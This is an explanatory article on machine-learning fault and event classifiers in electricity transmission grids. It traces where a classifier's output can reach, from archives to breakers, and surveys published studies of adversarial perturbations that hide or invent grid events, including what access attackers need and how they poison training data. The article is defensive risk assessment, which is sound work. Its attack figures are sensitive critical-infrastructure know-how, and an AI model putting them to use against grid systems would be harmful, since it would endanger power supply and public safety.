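# False Trips and Masked Faults: What a Fooled Grid Classifier Could Cause

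## How faults are detected, cleared and shown to operators

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to the places that use it. When a line develops a short circuit, automatic devices normally disconnect it within about a tenth of a second, long before a person could react. These devices have traditionally followed rules that engineers write and set. Researchers increasingly propose machine-learning models for part of this work, and for showing control-room staff what kind of disturbance has just occurred. A small, deliberate change to such a model's input can mislead it. The wrong output might disconnect a healthy line or leave a dangerous fault in place. The harm depends largely on the equipment and people around the model.

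### One short circuit from start to finish

A fault is an unintended electrical path, for example from a conductor through a fallen tree to the ground. Legal definitions are often wider: the European Commission, in its regulation on operating transmission systems, also counts a broken conductor or an interrupted circuit. Short circuits are the urgent case because of the current they draw. For a short circuit across all three phases of a line, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, approximate that current as

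I = V / |Zs + Zl + Rf|

where V is the phase voltage, Zs is the impedance (the alternating-current counterpart of resistance) of the network feeding the line, Zl is the impedance of the line up to the fault, and Rf is the resistance of the fault path itself. In normal operation the customers' load adds a large impedance to the bottom of the fraction. A short circuit bypasses the load, and the current jumps.

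The rise in current during a fault varies widely. In the simulated faults on a 90 kV line that Oelhaf and colleagues studied, the highest current at any measuring point ranged from 283 amperes to more than 27,000. Ordinary load could easily draw 283 amperes on such a line, so the size of the current does not always distinguish a fault from ordinary load.

A protective relay has to make the distinction. It measures current and voltage at one end of the line, through transformers that scale both down to safe levels, and compares them with its settings. The simplest relays respond to high current alone. A differential relay compares the current entering the line with the current leaving it, which should match if no current is leaking out in between. A distance relay divides voltage by current. On a 230 kV line with a total impedance of 40 ohms, carrying 500 amperes, the phase voltage is about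 133,000 volts, so the relay calculates roughly 266 ohms. If a solid short circuit then occurs halfway along the line, voltage drops sharply, current rises sharply, and the ratio falls to about 20 ohms. A relay with a setting of 32 ohms would then send a trip signal.

The trip signal goes to a circuit breaker, a switch built to interrupt fault current. The breakers at both ends of the line must open, because current can usually reach the fault from either side.

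NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, gives the timing of a real fault. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid.) On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which diverts surges to ground, failed on a 230 kV line in the eastern part of that grid. Voltage in the surrounding area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The protection cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds, or two and a half cycles of the 60 Hz current. About half a second later the breakers closed again automatically, a standard practice because many faults disappear once the current stops. This fault remained, and the breakers reclosed onto it repeatedly, producing six short circuits in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, before the controls left the line out of service. The cause was failed equipment,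 with no attack or machine learning involved.

Relays and breakers sometimes fail, so engineers do not rely on a single set. The relay that should act first is the primary protection, and important lines often have a second fast relay beside it. Backup protection consists of a function that opens the neighbouring breakers if the line's own breaker sticks, and relays at more distant substations that trip if the fault persists. It has a deliberate delay to give the primary protection time to work, so the faults it clears last longer and usually take more equipment out of service.

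### What reaches the control room

Operators do not take part in detecting or clearing a fault. They learn of it afterwards, mainly through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that brings measurements and breaker positions from substations to the control room. When a breaker opens, a contact on it changes state, and the operator's screen shows the change at the next scan. *BPA leads the nation with its use of synchrophasor technology* (2016), from the Bonneville Power Administration, gives a scan interval of two to four seconds. The *Synchrophasor Technology Fact Sheet* from NASPI, the North American industry group for high-speed grid measurement, gives four to six. In the 2024 case the breakers opened, reclosed and opened again in about six tenths of a second, so a scan every four seconds could have missed the sequence and shown only the breakers' final position.

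After protection clears a fault, which takes a fraction of a second, operators may spend minutes managing the effects on the grid. In the 2024 case, data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to their own backup supplies in response to the repeated voltage dips. Grid voltage rose to 7 percent above nominal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which support voltage, to bring it down. A similar but larger event occurred on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, protection correctly removed a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia after a mechanical failure, and about 3,800 MW of data-centre load then left the grid without warning. Operators reduced generation and needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limit. Neither event involved an attack or machine learning.

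Many control rooms receive a second, much faster stream of data from phasor measurement units (PMUs). A PMU reports voltage and current as phasors, which give each wave's size and its angle, meaning how far along its cycle the wave is at a given instant. A satellite clock stamps each report to within about a microsecond, so operators can compare angles measured hundreds of kilometres apart. A widening difference is a sign of stress between two regions. NASPI's *Synchrophasor System Benefits Fact Sheet* gives a typical rate of 30 reports a second, and the Bonneville figures go up to 120.

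That speed matters most for oscillations, in which power or voltage swings back and forth across part of the grid. IEEE Electrification (2021) shows one at about 4.3 swings a second, caused by unstable control of an inverter (the electronics that connect solar, wind and battery plants to the grid). With a scan every four seconds, about 17 swings pass between readings, so the readings look like scatter. A PMU at 30 reports a second captures about seven points on every swing.

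PMUs are still slow compared with relays. A PMU that sends 30 reports a second may capture a 42-millisecond fault in only one or two of them. The simulated relay data from Oelhaf and colleagues contain 6,400 samples a second, or nearly 270 over the same interval. A model that trips lines therefore needs the fast waveforms from the substation, while a model that names events for operators can usually work from PMU data.

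The same device can produce both kinds of data, because manufacturers have built PMU functions into many relays. The relay's trip signal travels a short distance to a breaker. According to NASPI, PMU reports pass through a local data concentrator and then a larger one, which aligns reports from many sites and sends them to displays, alarm processors and archives.

### Spare capacity and automatic schemes

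Losing one line is a routine event, and operators run the grid to withstand it. Under what the European Commission calls the (N-1) criterion, the elements that remain after a contingency must be able to handle the new situation without breaching operating limits. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch, such as a line, or a single injection, such as a generator.

Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW. With 450 MW on each, the grid is N-1 secure, because either line can fail and the other will carry 900 MW. It is not secure with 600 MW on each, because losing one line would push 1,200 MW onto the other. Even in the first case, the failure of one line leaves the other carrying 900 MW with no backup, and until operators rearrange the flows, a second loss could interrupt supply. The Commission calls this kind of condition the alert state, in which every limit is still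 satisfied but there is at least one further contingency that the available remedies could not handle.

Some of those remedies are automatic. A relay protects one piece of equipment, while a remedial action scheme (RAS) acts on the wider system when it detects a preset combination of conditions. A typical scheme protects a corridor that carries power away from a group of generators. If key lines in the corridor trip while the flow is high, the scheme immediately disconnects some of the generators, before the remaining lines overload or the generators fall out of step with the rest of the grid. At low flows this would be needless and costly, so operators or an automatic function arm the scheme (make it ready to act) only above a set flow. The scheme lets the corridor carry more power in normal times, but at those higher flows the grid is N-1 secure only if the scheme works.

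### Security, dependability and the threshold between them

Dependability is the ability of protection to operate when it should, and security is its ability to avoid operating when it should not. Security in this sense is separate from cybersecurity, so a relay that never trips without cause is secure even if it has no password.

It is difficult to make a relay catch more faults without also making it trip more often when there is no fault. A relay that trips on current alone, with a setting of 2,000 amperes, will ignore heavy load and most switching disturbances, but it will also miss a fault that draws 1,200 amperes. If the setting is lowered to 1,000 amperes, the relay will catch that fault but will also trip on the occasional harmless surge of 1,100 amperes. No setting gets every case right as long as some faults resemble some harmless conditions, so an engineer who moves the threshold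 is choosing which mistakes to accept. Faults with high resistance, such as a conductor lying on dry ground, cause much of the overlap because they draw so little current.

Setting a trained detector involves the same choice. The detector estimates the probability of a fault and signals a trip when the estimate exceeds a threshold. For one model that Oelhaf and colleagues tested, raising the threshold from 0.137 to 0.998 cut false trips from 0.079 to 0.001 percent of the harmless moments it classified, but increased missed trips from 0.007 to 1.575 percent of the faulted ones.

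Better measurements, a better method or a second relay can reduce the overlap, but adding a relay still involves a trade-off between dependability and security. If either relay can trip the line, dependability rises, but so does the chance of a mistaken trip. If the two relays must agree, dependability and the chance of a mistaken trip both fall. *Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2010) therefore compares schemes with different degrees of redundancy on dependability, security and cost together.

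Regulators use the term misoperation for protection that trips unnecessarily, trips late or fails to trip. Misoperations are a normal part of running a grid. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment*, from one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, counts 133 in its region in 2024, down from 277 in 2016. Relay failures and incorrect settings were the leading causes. The 2024 misoperation with the highest risk score was a failure to trip a generator during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. It was caused by an error that staff had left in place after working on the equipment. Any harm from a fooled classifier would come on top of these misoperations, which are part of the reason the grid has backup protection and spare capacity.

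### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A fault or event classifier is a trained model that assigns grid measurements to a class, such as normal, fault, generator loss or oscillation. An engineer sets a distance relay by writing down a rule in ohms, whereas a classifier's developer supplies thousands of labelled examples and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. One of the models in the Oelhaf study takes the last 20 milliseconds of 48 voltage and current signals, a little over 6,000 numbers, and outputs a fault probability every 2.5 milliseconds. A classifier can detect patterns that nobody thought to write into a rule, but its response to an input unlike its training data is much harder to predict. Oelhaf and colleagues tested on simulated faults with ideal, synchronised measurements, and they do not consider their results evidence that the models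 are ready for deployment.

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that makes it give a wrong answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters only the input to a model that is already trained and in use. Familiar demonstrations use images, where a change too slight for a person to notice can move a picture into a class the attacker chose, but the same can happen with measurements. A classifier in effect draws boundaries between its classes, and an input near a boundary needs only a slight push to cross it. Random noise pushes in all directions and usually does little harm, whereas an adversarial perturbation is chosen to push the input across a boundary. Developers can train models to resist such changes, but NIST describes a trade-off between this robustness and accuracy on ordinary inputs.

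The perturbation alters the measurement data but leaves the current in the line unchanged. If a classifier labels a real short circuit as normal, the short circuit continues to heat the conductors and lower the voltage, and any other relay with accurate measurements can still detect it. If the classifier labels a healthy line as faulted, the line keeps operating normally until a breaker opens.

### Four wrong outcomes

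The effect of a wrong answer depends on whether it reaches a relay or a display, and on whether it signals a false fault or hides a real one.

| Outcome | On the grid | Classifier's answer | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False trip | No fault on the equipment | Fault | A breaker disconnects equipment that should have stayed in service |
| Missed trip | Real fault | No fault | The breaker opens late or not at all |
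| Invented event | Nothing of the kind has happened | Event or oscillation | Operators receive an alarm or label for it |
| Hidden event | Real fault, event or oscillation | Normal, or the wrong class | Operators receive no alarm, or a misleading one |

Missed trips and hidden events are both masked faults, because in each case a real problem is mistaken for something harmless. A missed trip matters within milliseconds, and backup protection may deal with it before anyone in the control room knows. A hidden event may matter only over minutes, and its effect depends on what the operators would have done if they had known about it.

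A false trip can happen during a nearby fault, if the relay on a healthy line trips along with the one on the faulted line. NERC's definition of a misoperation covers needless operation under both fault and non-fault conditions. A wrong label can hide an event as effectively as a missing alarm. For example, if a display attributes an oscillation to a generator that has just tripped, operators may look for the cause in the wrong place.

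Most published error rates describe the model's output, not what happens on the grid. Oelhaf and colleagues, for example, use "trip" to mean that the detector's output crossed its threshold, and they state that this is not a confirmed breaker operation. The breaker may need several positive outputs in a row or confirmation from a second relay before it opens, or the detector may not be connected to it at all.

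## Establishing where the classifier's answer goes

A classifier's output affects equipment only when a device, program or person acts on it. The first step in assessing a fooled classifier is therefore to trace its output to every recipient and find out what each does with it. Each path ends at a breaker, a person's decision or an archive.

Suppose a utility installs a fault classifier in a substation and sends its output to three places. A database stores every label for engineers. The control-room display shows an alarm when the label is "fault". A cable runs to a spare input on the line relay, but the relay's settings ignore that input. With those settings, a wrong label could mislead an engineer or operator but could not trip the line. If an engineer later adds the spare input to the relay's trip logic, a wrong label could trip the line even though the model and wiring haven't changed.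 The utility therefore has to trace the output through settings as well as wiring, and repeat the trace whenever either changes.

The destination also matters in the ratings that *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) gives to uses of AI on the grid. The researchers, at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, rated each use by the consequences of an attack on it, with criteria such as the size and length of an outage, safety and cost. Predictive maintenance received the lowest rating, fault location a moderate-to-high one, and real-time autonomous protection the highest. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and they caution that a use rated moderate at one utility could deserve a high rating at another, depending on how the utility connects the model and how much it relies on it.

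### Six positions, from the archive to the breaker

A model that only analyses events afterwards has the least authority. Engineers might use one to sort last month's disturbance recordings, with hours or weeks to check its labels against relay and breaker records. A wrong label has no immediate effect on the grid, but an engineer might later leave a faulty relay setting in place because the model gave the wrong cause for a misoperation. Labels can also become training data. Stewart and colleagues describe developers using relay logs to mark past events as "fault" or "no fault" when training a detector. If a fooled classifier supplied those labels instead, the next model could reproduce its mistakes.

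A classifier's answer may go to engineers as advice, such as an estimate of where on a line a fault occurred or a recommendation for a new relay setting. Engineers may have only minutes to use this advice when customers are waiting for power, or they may have weeks. A wrong location estimate can send a crew to dig in the wrong place, which keeps the line out of service longer even if the relay cleared the fault correctly.

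An alarm on an operator display is useful for seconds to minutes. According to Stewart and colleagues, a control-room anomaly detector might need PMU data no more than a few seconds old. The alarm does not open breakers itself, but an operator who believes a false alarm might disconnect healthy equipment by hand. That would be a false trip even though no relay was involved.

If the classifier's output feeds a remedial action scheme, no person reviews it before the scheme acts. The scheme responds in a fraction of a second if it is armed and its other conditions hold. A classifier that wrongly reports the loss of a line could cause the scheme to disconnect healthy generators. If the classifier misses a real loss, the generators could keep running when the remaining lines cannot carry their output.

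A model can also be set up to permit or veto a relay's trips. With permission logic, the relay can trip the breaker only if the model reports a fault, whereas a veto lets the model block a trip that would otherwise go ahead. Under either arrangement, a wrong "no fault" can keep the breaker closed, while a wrong "fault" trips nothing unless the relay also wrongly detects a fault.

The classifier has the most authority when its output is itself the trip signal, which leaves almost no time to check that output. In simulations by Oelhaf and colleagues, the three trained detectors typically gave their first positive output 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds after the fault began. Those figures exclude measurement filtering, communication, computing time and breaker movement, so a working system would be slower, but still far too fast for a person to intervene.

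The same simulations show why an engineer would hesitate to connect such an output directly to a breaker. After a fault had cleared, the most accurate detector gave a false "fault" in only 0.138 percent of its decisions. But it made several hundred decisions in each one-second simulation, and 11.3 percent of the simulations contained at least one false output after clearing. With a direct connection, about one cleared fault in nine would have led to an unnecessary trip signal. Requiring three positive outputs in a row might prevent some of these signals, but it would add 5 milliseconds to the response because the detector gives one output every 2.5 milliseconds. Oelhaf and colleagues suggest studying such rules but did not test them.

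The times in the table are rough ranges, and any particular installation may differ.

| Position | Time to act | Who or what must agree before equipment moves | Wrong outcomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis after the event | Hours to months | An engineer, who can check other records | Invented or hidden event in the records, with no immediate effect on the grid |
| Advice to engineers | Minutes to weeks | The engineer or crew who would carry out the advice | Invented or hidden event; a false or missed trip later if the advice leads to a wrong relay setting |
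| Alarm on an operator display | Seconds to minutes | The operator | Invented or hidden event; a false trip if the operator disconnects healthy equipment in response |
| Input to a remedial action scheme | Usually less than a second | The scheme's other conditions, including arming | False trip of generators or customers; missed trip if the scheme should disconnect them and does not |
| Permission or veto over a relay | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | The relay | Missed trip; a false trip only if the relay is also wrong |
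| Direct trip | Milliseconds | Nothing else, unless engineers add a condition | False trip; missed trip if no other relay detects the fault |

If an output goes to several destinations, the utility should assess each one. The destination with the most authority usually determines the worst immediate result, but an advisory path can still cause harm of its own, for example by hiding an oscillation that no relay would have acted on.

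### What grid operators use in 2025 and 2026

Grid operators and regulators mostly report using machine learning for forecasting, inspection and planning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists the uses at one operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages about 90 percent of the state's electric load. Its models forecast battery charge and the power large flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find the faulty input data behind strange market prices, because some errors had escaped its rule-based checks for more than six months. That tool would count as analysis after the event.

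ERCOT lists oscillation detection only as a potential use, in which a model would learn how oscillations travel through the network and trace them back to their origin. ERCOT calls its assessment of these potential uses preliminary. Its list of current uses includes no protection function, but this is weak evidence about relays, since ERCOT operates the grid and other companies own the lines and the equipment that protects them.

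*Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the regional reliability regulator Texas RE, gives a similar list of four groups of real operational uses: inspecting lines with drones and image recognition; forecasting load; rating lines and scoring equipment health; and monitoring vegetation. In Dziho's diagram of a model in use, an operator reviews each result before anyone makes a decision.

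The available evidence suggests that control-room alarms rely more on conventional software than on machine learning. Stewart and colleagues report that many control centres already use PMU analytics to detect oscillations and other events, and that the industry is exploring machine learning to flag anomalies automatically.

They also report pilots of advisory tools. California's grid operator was testing OATI Genie, an assistant that extracts key facts from written outage reports and relates them to system data so that staff can judge an outage's effect more quickly. Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, expected to begin pilots in the winter of 2025–26 of a tool for studying the effects of proposed power stations, which took 18 to 27 months. Neither tool identifies live faults, and neither would give an attacker a route to a breaker unless the operator connected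 it to something else.

Commercial products that a utility could buy are not necessarily in service. Stewart and colleagues list a GE Vernova product under fault location. They also describe plans by the meter manufacturer Itron to add NVIDIA processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. One potential application is real-time fault detection, but the description does not establish that the output would control a switch, since a meter could simply report the fault.

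### Whether a model can open a breaker in service

The closest to a working example is Entergy Louisiana, a utility that applies AI to smart-meter data. Stewart and colleagues call this a successful case of closed-loop optimisation, meaning the system acts on its own output. They repeat a trade-press report that it has prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. Rerouting power involves operating switches, so a model may have influenced switching there.

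The account does not make clear whether the model's output selects the switches that reroute power. It also describes the system as predicting which local transformers are close to failure so that crews can replace them first, which requires no automatic switching. The model is advisory if it only chooses transformers for replacement and ordinary automation does the rerouting, but it controls equipment directly if its output selects the switches. In either case, the equipment is on the distribution network, which delivers power locally. The account does not describe a model tripping a transmission line during a fault.

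A classifier's answer might also reach the grid through wildfire prevention. Stewart and colleagues write that utilities in regions such as California use sensors and AI to detect dangerous conditions near power lines, and that a warning of high fire risk can trigger actions such as disconnecting a line or changing its protection settings. They do not identify a utility where this happens without a person's approval. Approval matters because an attacker who induced a warning would cut off customers immediately in an automatic system, but would first have to convince an operator in a supervised one.

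Their product list also has a category for autonomous grid control, which covers changing protection settings and reacting to changes in frequency and voltage. Their example is Grid Aware, from Google's Tapestry project, but they name no utility that uses it to control protection. They recommend that any AI controlling a transmission breaker be under human supervision.

None of these cases establishes that a machine-learning model can trip a transmission breaker in service today, but they do not rule it out. Stewart and colleagues state that their product list is incomplete, and the ERCOT and Texas RE documents do not survey the relays that transmission companies own. All three documents are American, so they are a poor guide to practice elsewhere. The owner of a particular line can settle the question for that line by checking the relay settings and trip-logic diagrams.

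Research papers give a very different impression, because many describe models built to do a relay's work. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 studies published from 2020 to 2024. The models typically analyse between 1 and 100 milliseconds of measurements, which suits a relay's response time. Only 16 percent of the studies, or about 19, used any real-world data. Using such data does not mean a model was deployed, since a researcher can run it on old recordings without connecting it to anything.

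Most of the tests also assumed measurements without noise, gaps or delays. The reviewers excluded cybersecurity studies, including those on false measurement data, so the accuracy figures they collected do not measure performance under attack. A paper reporting near-perfect fault detection is evidence that someone has proposed a model for making trip decisions, but it does not show that a utility has given a model that authority.

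### How far advisory use limits harm

If present-day models mostly advise people, fooling one could generally do little damage when the fault is a short circuit, because relays clear short circuits regardless of what appears on a screen. An operator or engineer can also compare the model's answer with other measurements before acting.

This protection is weaker when the model misses a problem, because no alarm prompts the operator to look. As a teaching example, Dziho trained a small classifier to identify points on a network at risk of abnormal voltage. In 45 test cases, it raised 2 false alarms and missed 5 of the 21 real risks. An operator who checked every warning would have caught both false alarms but none of the misses. To catch those, the operator would also have had to check the points labelled normal, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

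Requiring an operator's approval also provides little check when time is short. ERCOT suggests that language models could one day interpret the state of the grid during an emergency and recommend actions such as load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to keep the rest of the system running. An operator with twenty minutes could test such a recommendation against other data, but one with thirty seconds could do little more than accept or reject it, and accepting it will seem safer if the model has usually been right.

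Operators can come to rely on a classifier even without an emergency. Suppose they check every part of a display for oscillations during the classifier's first month, but after a year of accurate alarms, they look only when an alarm sounds. The classifier's official role is unchanged, but operators now treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the grid is healthy. An attacker who could hide an oscillation would gain far more in the second year than in the first month.

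Stewart and colleagues warn that over-reliance on AI may reduce manual checks, so that failures go unnoticed until they become critical, and that staff may lose the skill to do the work themselves or to recognise a dangerous recommendation. They also cite a RAND study in which giving AI assistance to only some operators could lead to poorly matched decisions. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but Stewart and colleagues do not measure how often operators in a working control room accept a wrong answer, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

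A utility may also increase a model's authority on purpose. Stewart and colleagues recommend starting with "shadow mode", in which the model runs beside human decision-makers for some months without affecting anything. People then approve or reject its recommendations. If it meets clear criteria, such as being correct 99 percent of the time, the utility can let it carry out specific functions automatically.

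A single accuracy figure is a poor basis for that last step. Suppose a pilot produces 1,000 answers and includes only five real faults. A model that labelled everything "normal" would be correct 99.5 percent of the time while missing all five. Even if a model caught every fault, a pilot in which nobody altered the measurements would show only that it handles ordinary inputs, and would provide almost no evidence of how it handles adversarial perturbations.

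Stewart and colleagues recommend further safeguards, including tests with adversarial inputs, a manual override and a plan for when the AI classifies a major fault as normal. They also propose running simple rules alongside the model to catch unsafe recommendations. They say a utility can relax such checks as trust grows, though they still see value in keeping them as a safety net. The case for keeping them is stronger when deliberate attack is possible. An independent check is most useful during an attack, and a long run of correct answers beforehand may mean only that nobody has yet tried to fool the model.

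Leaving a model in an advisory role has drawbacks too. Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of not using AI for fault detection as high, because manual methods may not keep up during widespread events and a fallen line can start a fire if the response is slow. A utility could reasonably decide that faster action is worth some added exposure. It should make that decision openly and trace again where the model's output goes.

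A classifier can also gain authority without anyone deciding that it should. It might write its estimate of a fault's location to a database, and the team that runs it might treat the estimate as advice for repair crews. Two years later, another team might write a program that reads the database and opens distribution switches around the estimated location. The classifier would be unchanged and still documented as advisory, but a wrong location could now disconnect a healthy section of the network and leave the damaged one connected. Stewart and colleagues call fault location a "precursor to grid control", and this is one way it could lead to control.

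Tracing the classifier's output only as far as the database would miss the danger. A second trace, backwards from each breaker or switch through every signal that can operate or block it, would find the program and then the classifier behind it.

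## Establishing which wrong answers an attacker could induce

A utility that knows where a classifier's output goes can identify which wrong answers would cause harm, but it also needs to know whether an attacker could induce them. Overall accuracy under attack does not show this, because it combines hidden events, invented events and wrong labels. These three errors are the ones to look for here, because most published attacks on PMU event classifiers involve models that would inform people rather than models attached to relays.

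### Hiding and inventing events in real recordings

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Network-based Power System Event Classification Models*, Cheng, Yamashita and Yu (2022) attacked classifiers trained on real PMU recordings from the Eastern and Western Interconnections, the two largest grids in the United States. They had 1,147 recordings from the East and 1,204 from the West, and took the labels from utilities' and grid operators' event logs. The four classes were line events (which they also call voltage events), generator events, oscillations and normal operation. Each recording covers 12 seconds of active power, reactive power, voltage and frequency, reported 30 times a second. A Western recording includes data from 41 PMUs, so it contains 360 × 41 × 4, or 59,040, numbers.

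The researchers assumed an attacker who knew everything about the model and could alter all of those numbers. They tested four versions of the classifier, and small changes reduced every version's accuracy to below 50 percent. In one example, the model had correctly labelled a recording as normal with 99 percent confidence. After a change of about 0.2 percent of the recording's overall size, the model labelled it a generator event with 68 percent confidence.

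"Size" here has an exact meaning. If η₁, η₂ and so on are the changes to the individual numbers, the size of the whole perturbation is

‖η‖ = √(η₁² + η₂² + … + ηₙ²)

For the Western grid, Cheng and colleagues measured the average size of the change needed to move a recording from its correct class to a particular wrong one. They used the version of the classifier that had best resisted attack.

| Type of event | Change needed to hide a real one as normal | Change needed to make normal data look like one | Hiding compared with inventing |
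|---|---|---|---|
| Line event | 9.05 | 3.93 | 2.3 times as large |
| Generator event | 5.18 | 3.67 | 1.4 times as large |
| Oscillation | 3.20 | 3.16 | About the same |

The normal recording in the example above has a size of 243. The change that hid a line event was about 3.7 percent of that size, and the change that hid an oscillation was about 1.3 percent.

Hiding a line event therefore took more than twice as large a change as inventing one. Cheng and colleagues point out that line events usually leave one or more sharp jolts in the data, which an attacker has to outweigh to make the model classify the event as normal. Oscillations were about equally easy to hide and to invent. A weak oscillation may differ little from the grid's ordinary movement, which would explain why small changes were enough for both, although the researchers did not test this.

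Making a line event look like a generator event took a smaller change on average (6.13) than making it look normal (9.05). But making an oscillation look normal took a smaller change than making it look like a line event (4.29) or a generator event (4.38).

These figures are better evidence for the order of difficulty than for the exact ratios. They describe one classifier on one grid, and if they come from the test recordings, which made up a fifth of the data, the averages for normal data are based on only about 20 recordings. Smaller changes can also work. A more efficient attack fooled the same classifier on half of the Western recordings with an average change of 5.17, while the method behind the table needed 8.26.

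The mix of training data might also have affected the result, but it was probably not the main reason. The Western set contained 625 line events and only 99 normal recordings, which could bias a model towards classifying inputs as line events. If that were the main reason, normal data should have been the easiest to push into the line-event class, but it was the hardest.

### Faults reported as normal or as something else

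In an earlier study, *Black Box Attack on Machine Learning Assisted Wide Area Monitoring and Protection*, Biswal, Misra and Tayeen (2020) tested directly whether an attacker could hide simulated faults. They simulated disturbances on a model of the western US grid and recorded five seconds of voltage and frequency from the ten PMUs with the strongest signal. They intended their classifier as a supervisory layer at the control centre, to detect disturbances that local protection had missed.

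The attack reduced the share of faults that the classifier recognised as disturbances from 100 to 89.2 percent, so about 37 of the 344 faults passed as normal. Recognition fell from 100 to 93 percent for generation losses and from 94 to 82 percent for large motors switching off. In a separate test, the attack made the model confuse one disturbance with another, and overall accuracy fell from 93.8 to 82 percent. The researchers did not try to make normal data look like a disturbance, so their results cannot show whether that is easier than making a disturbance look normal.

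Niazazari and Livani (2019), in *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis*, used much faster data, 20,000 voltage samples a second from three points on a small simulated grid. Their classifier distinguished faults from two routine operations, energising a line and switching on a capacitor bank, and had no "normal" class. The attack changed its answer in 76 percent of cases. Some of those errors could be as serious as a hidden event, because a fault labelled as routine switching looks harmless. Others would be routine operations labelled as faults. Niazazari and Livani do not report how many errors were of each kind.

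In *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models* (Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar, 2024), the only possible error was a wrong label. The classifiers distinguished the loss of a generator from the loss of a large customer load on a simulated 500-bus grid (a bus is a junction where lines and equipment connect). A score of 1 meant perfect separation, 0.5 was no better than chance, and 0 meant the classifier always ranked the two events the wrong way round. When the attacker knew the model, altering 2 or 3 of the 95 PMUs brought the score close to zero.

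Confusing the loss of a generator with the loss of load could be worse than giving no answer, because the first lowers the grid's frequency, the second raises it, and the two call for opposite responses. An operator could catch this mistake by checking the frequency at any PMU the attacker had not altered. An altered PMU might also stand out beside its neighbours, because Bahwal and colleagues let the attacker double the strength of some components of the signal.

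An attacker can also make a classifier report the wrong location for a fault. Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids*, attacked a model that assigned faults on a simulated distribution network to one of four zones. The attack cut the model's accuracy from 71 to about 16 percent, which is worse than guessing. They say such errors could send a repair crew to the wrong zone.

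### What the attacker has to know and control

Attacks were most effective when researchers assumed the attacker had the most access. The table shows what each group allowed its attacker. It includes two later studies by Cheng's group, *A Hybrid Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Power System Event Classifiers* (Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024) and *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability* (Cheng, Yu and Follum, 2025). It also includes a study of altered training data, *Feature Collusion Attack on PMU Data-driven Event Classification* (Ghasemkhani, Haridas and colleagues).

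| Study | Data | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niazazari and Livani, 2019 | Simulated | About 200 past events, used to build a stand-in model | Up to all three measuring points |
| Biswal and colleagues, 2020 | Simulated | A twin of the model, with the same design | Data from ten PMUs |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2022 | Real, East and West | The whole model | Every PMU |
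| Bahwal and colleagues, 2024 | Simulated | The whole model, or only past data and how the operator processes it | 1 to 20 of 95 PMUs |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 | Real, West | The model's answers to as many as 40,000 trial inputs | Every PMU |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2025 | Real, West | Its answers to 1,000 trial inputs, plus a stand-in model | Every PMU, within limits on added noise |
| Ghasemkhani and colleagues | Real, West | The full dataset and event logs | The data used for training |

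In 2024 Cheng's group called full knowledge of the model unrealistic and studied an attacker who could only submit inputs and see the model's answers. The attack succeeded on 13 percent of recordings under the tightest limits on the number of trials and the size of the change, and on 74 percent under the loosest.

The 2025 study cut the attacker's allowance to 1,000 trials and required the altered data to look about as noisy as the original. The attack still fooled four classifiers on 36 to 65 percent of recordings. The study directly follows the 2022 work but, like the 2024 study, counts any wrong answer as a success, so the comparison between hiding faults and inventing them still depends on the 2022 figures.

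Even an attacker limited to 1,000 trials would need a good deal of access. A classifier that examined consecutive 12-second windows of a live feed would take more than three hours to give 1,000 answers and more than five days to give 40,000. The trials also all have to use variations of the same recording, which a live feed would not repeat. In practice the attacker would need a way to run the classifier privately on chosen data.

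An attacker without that access could prepare the change on a different model and hope it also works on the target. Cheng, Yu and Follum tested this with five model designs and three attack methods. In 55 of the 60 combinations, fewer than 40 percent of the changes made for one design also fooled the other. The five exceptions all involved closely related designs or one particular pair. The researchers note that rates between different designs can exceed 60 percent for images.

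A low rate of this kind does not prove that a classifier is robust. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, tested models that look for cyberattacks in grid data. One model scored 0.56 before any attack, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. An attack designed for a different model lowered its score only to 0.52, but an attack designed for the model itself lowered it to 0.01.

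The attacker might instead alter the recordings the model learns from. Ghasemkhani and colleagues added 1,000 altered recordings to a training set of about 5,500, and in the worst case the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 50.9 percent. Their model distinguished three kinds of event and had no normal class, so every error mistook one kind of event for another. An attacker with this access would not need to alter live measurements, but would have to act before the utility trained the model.

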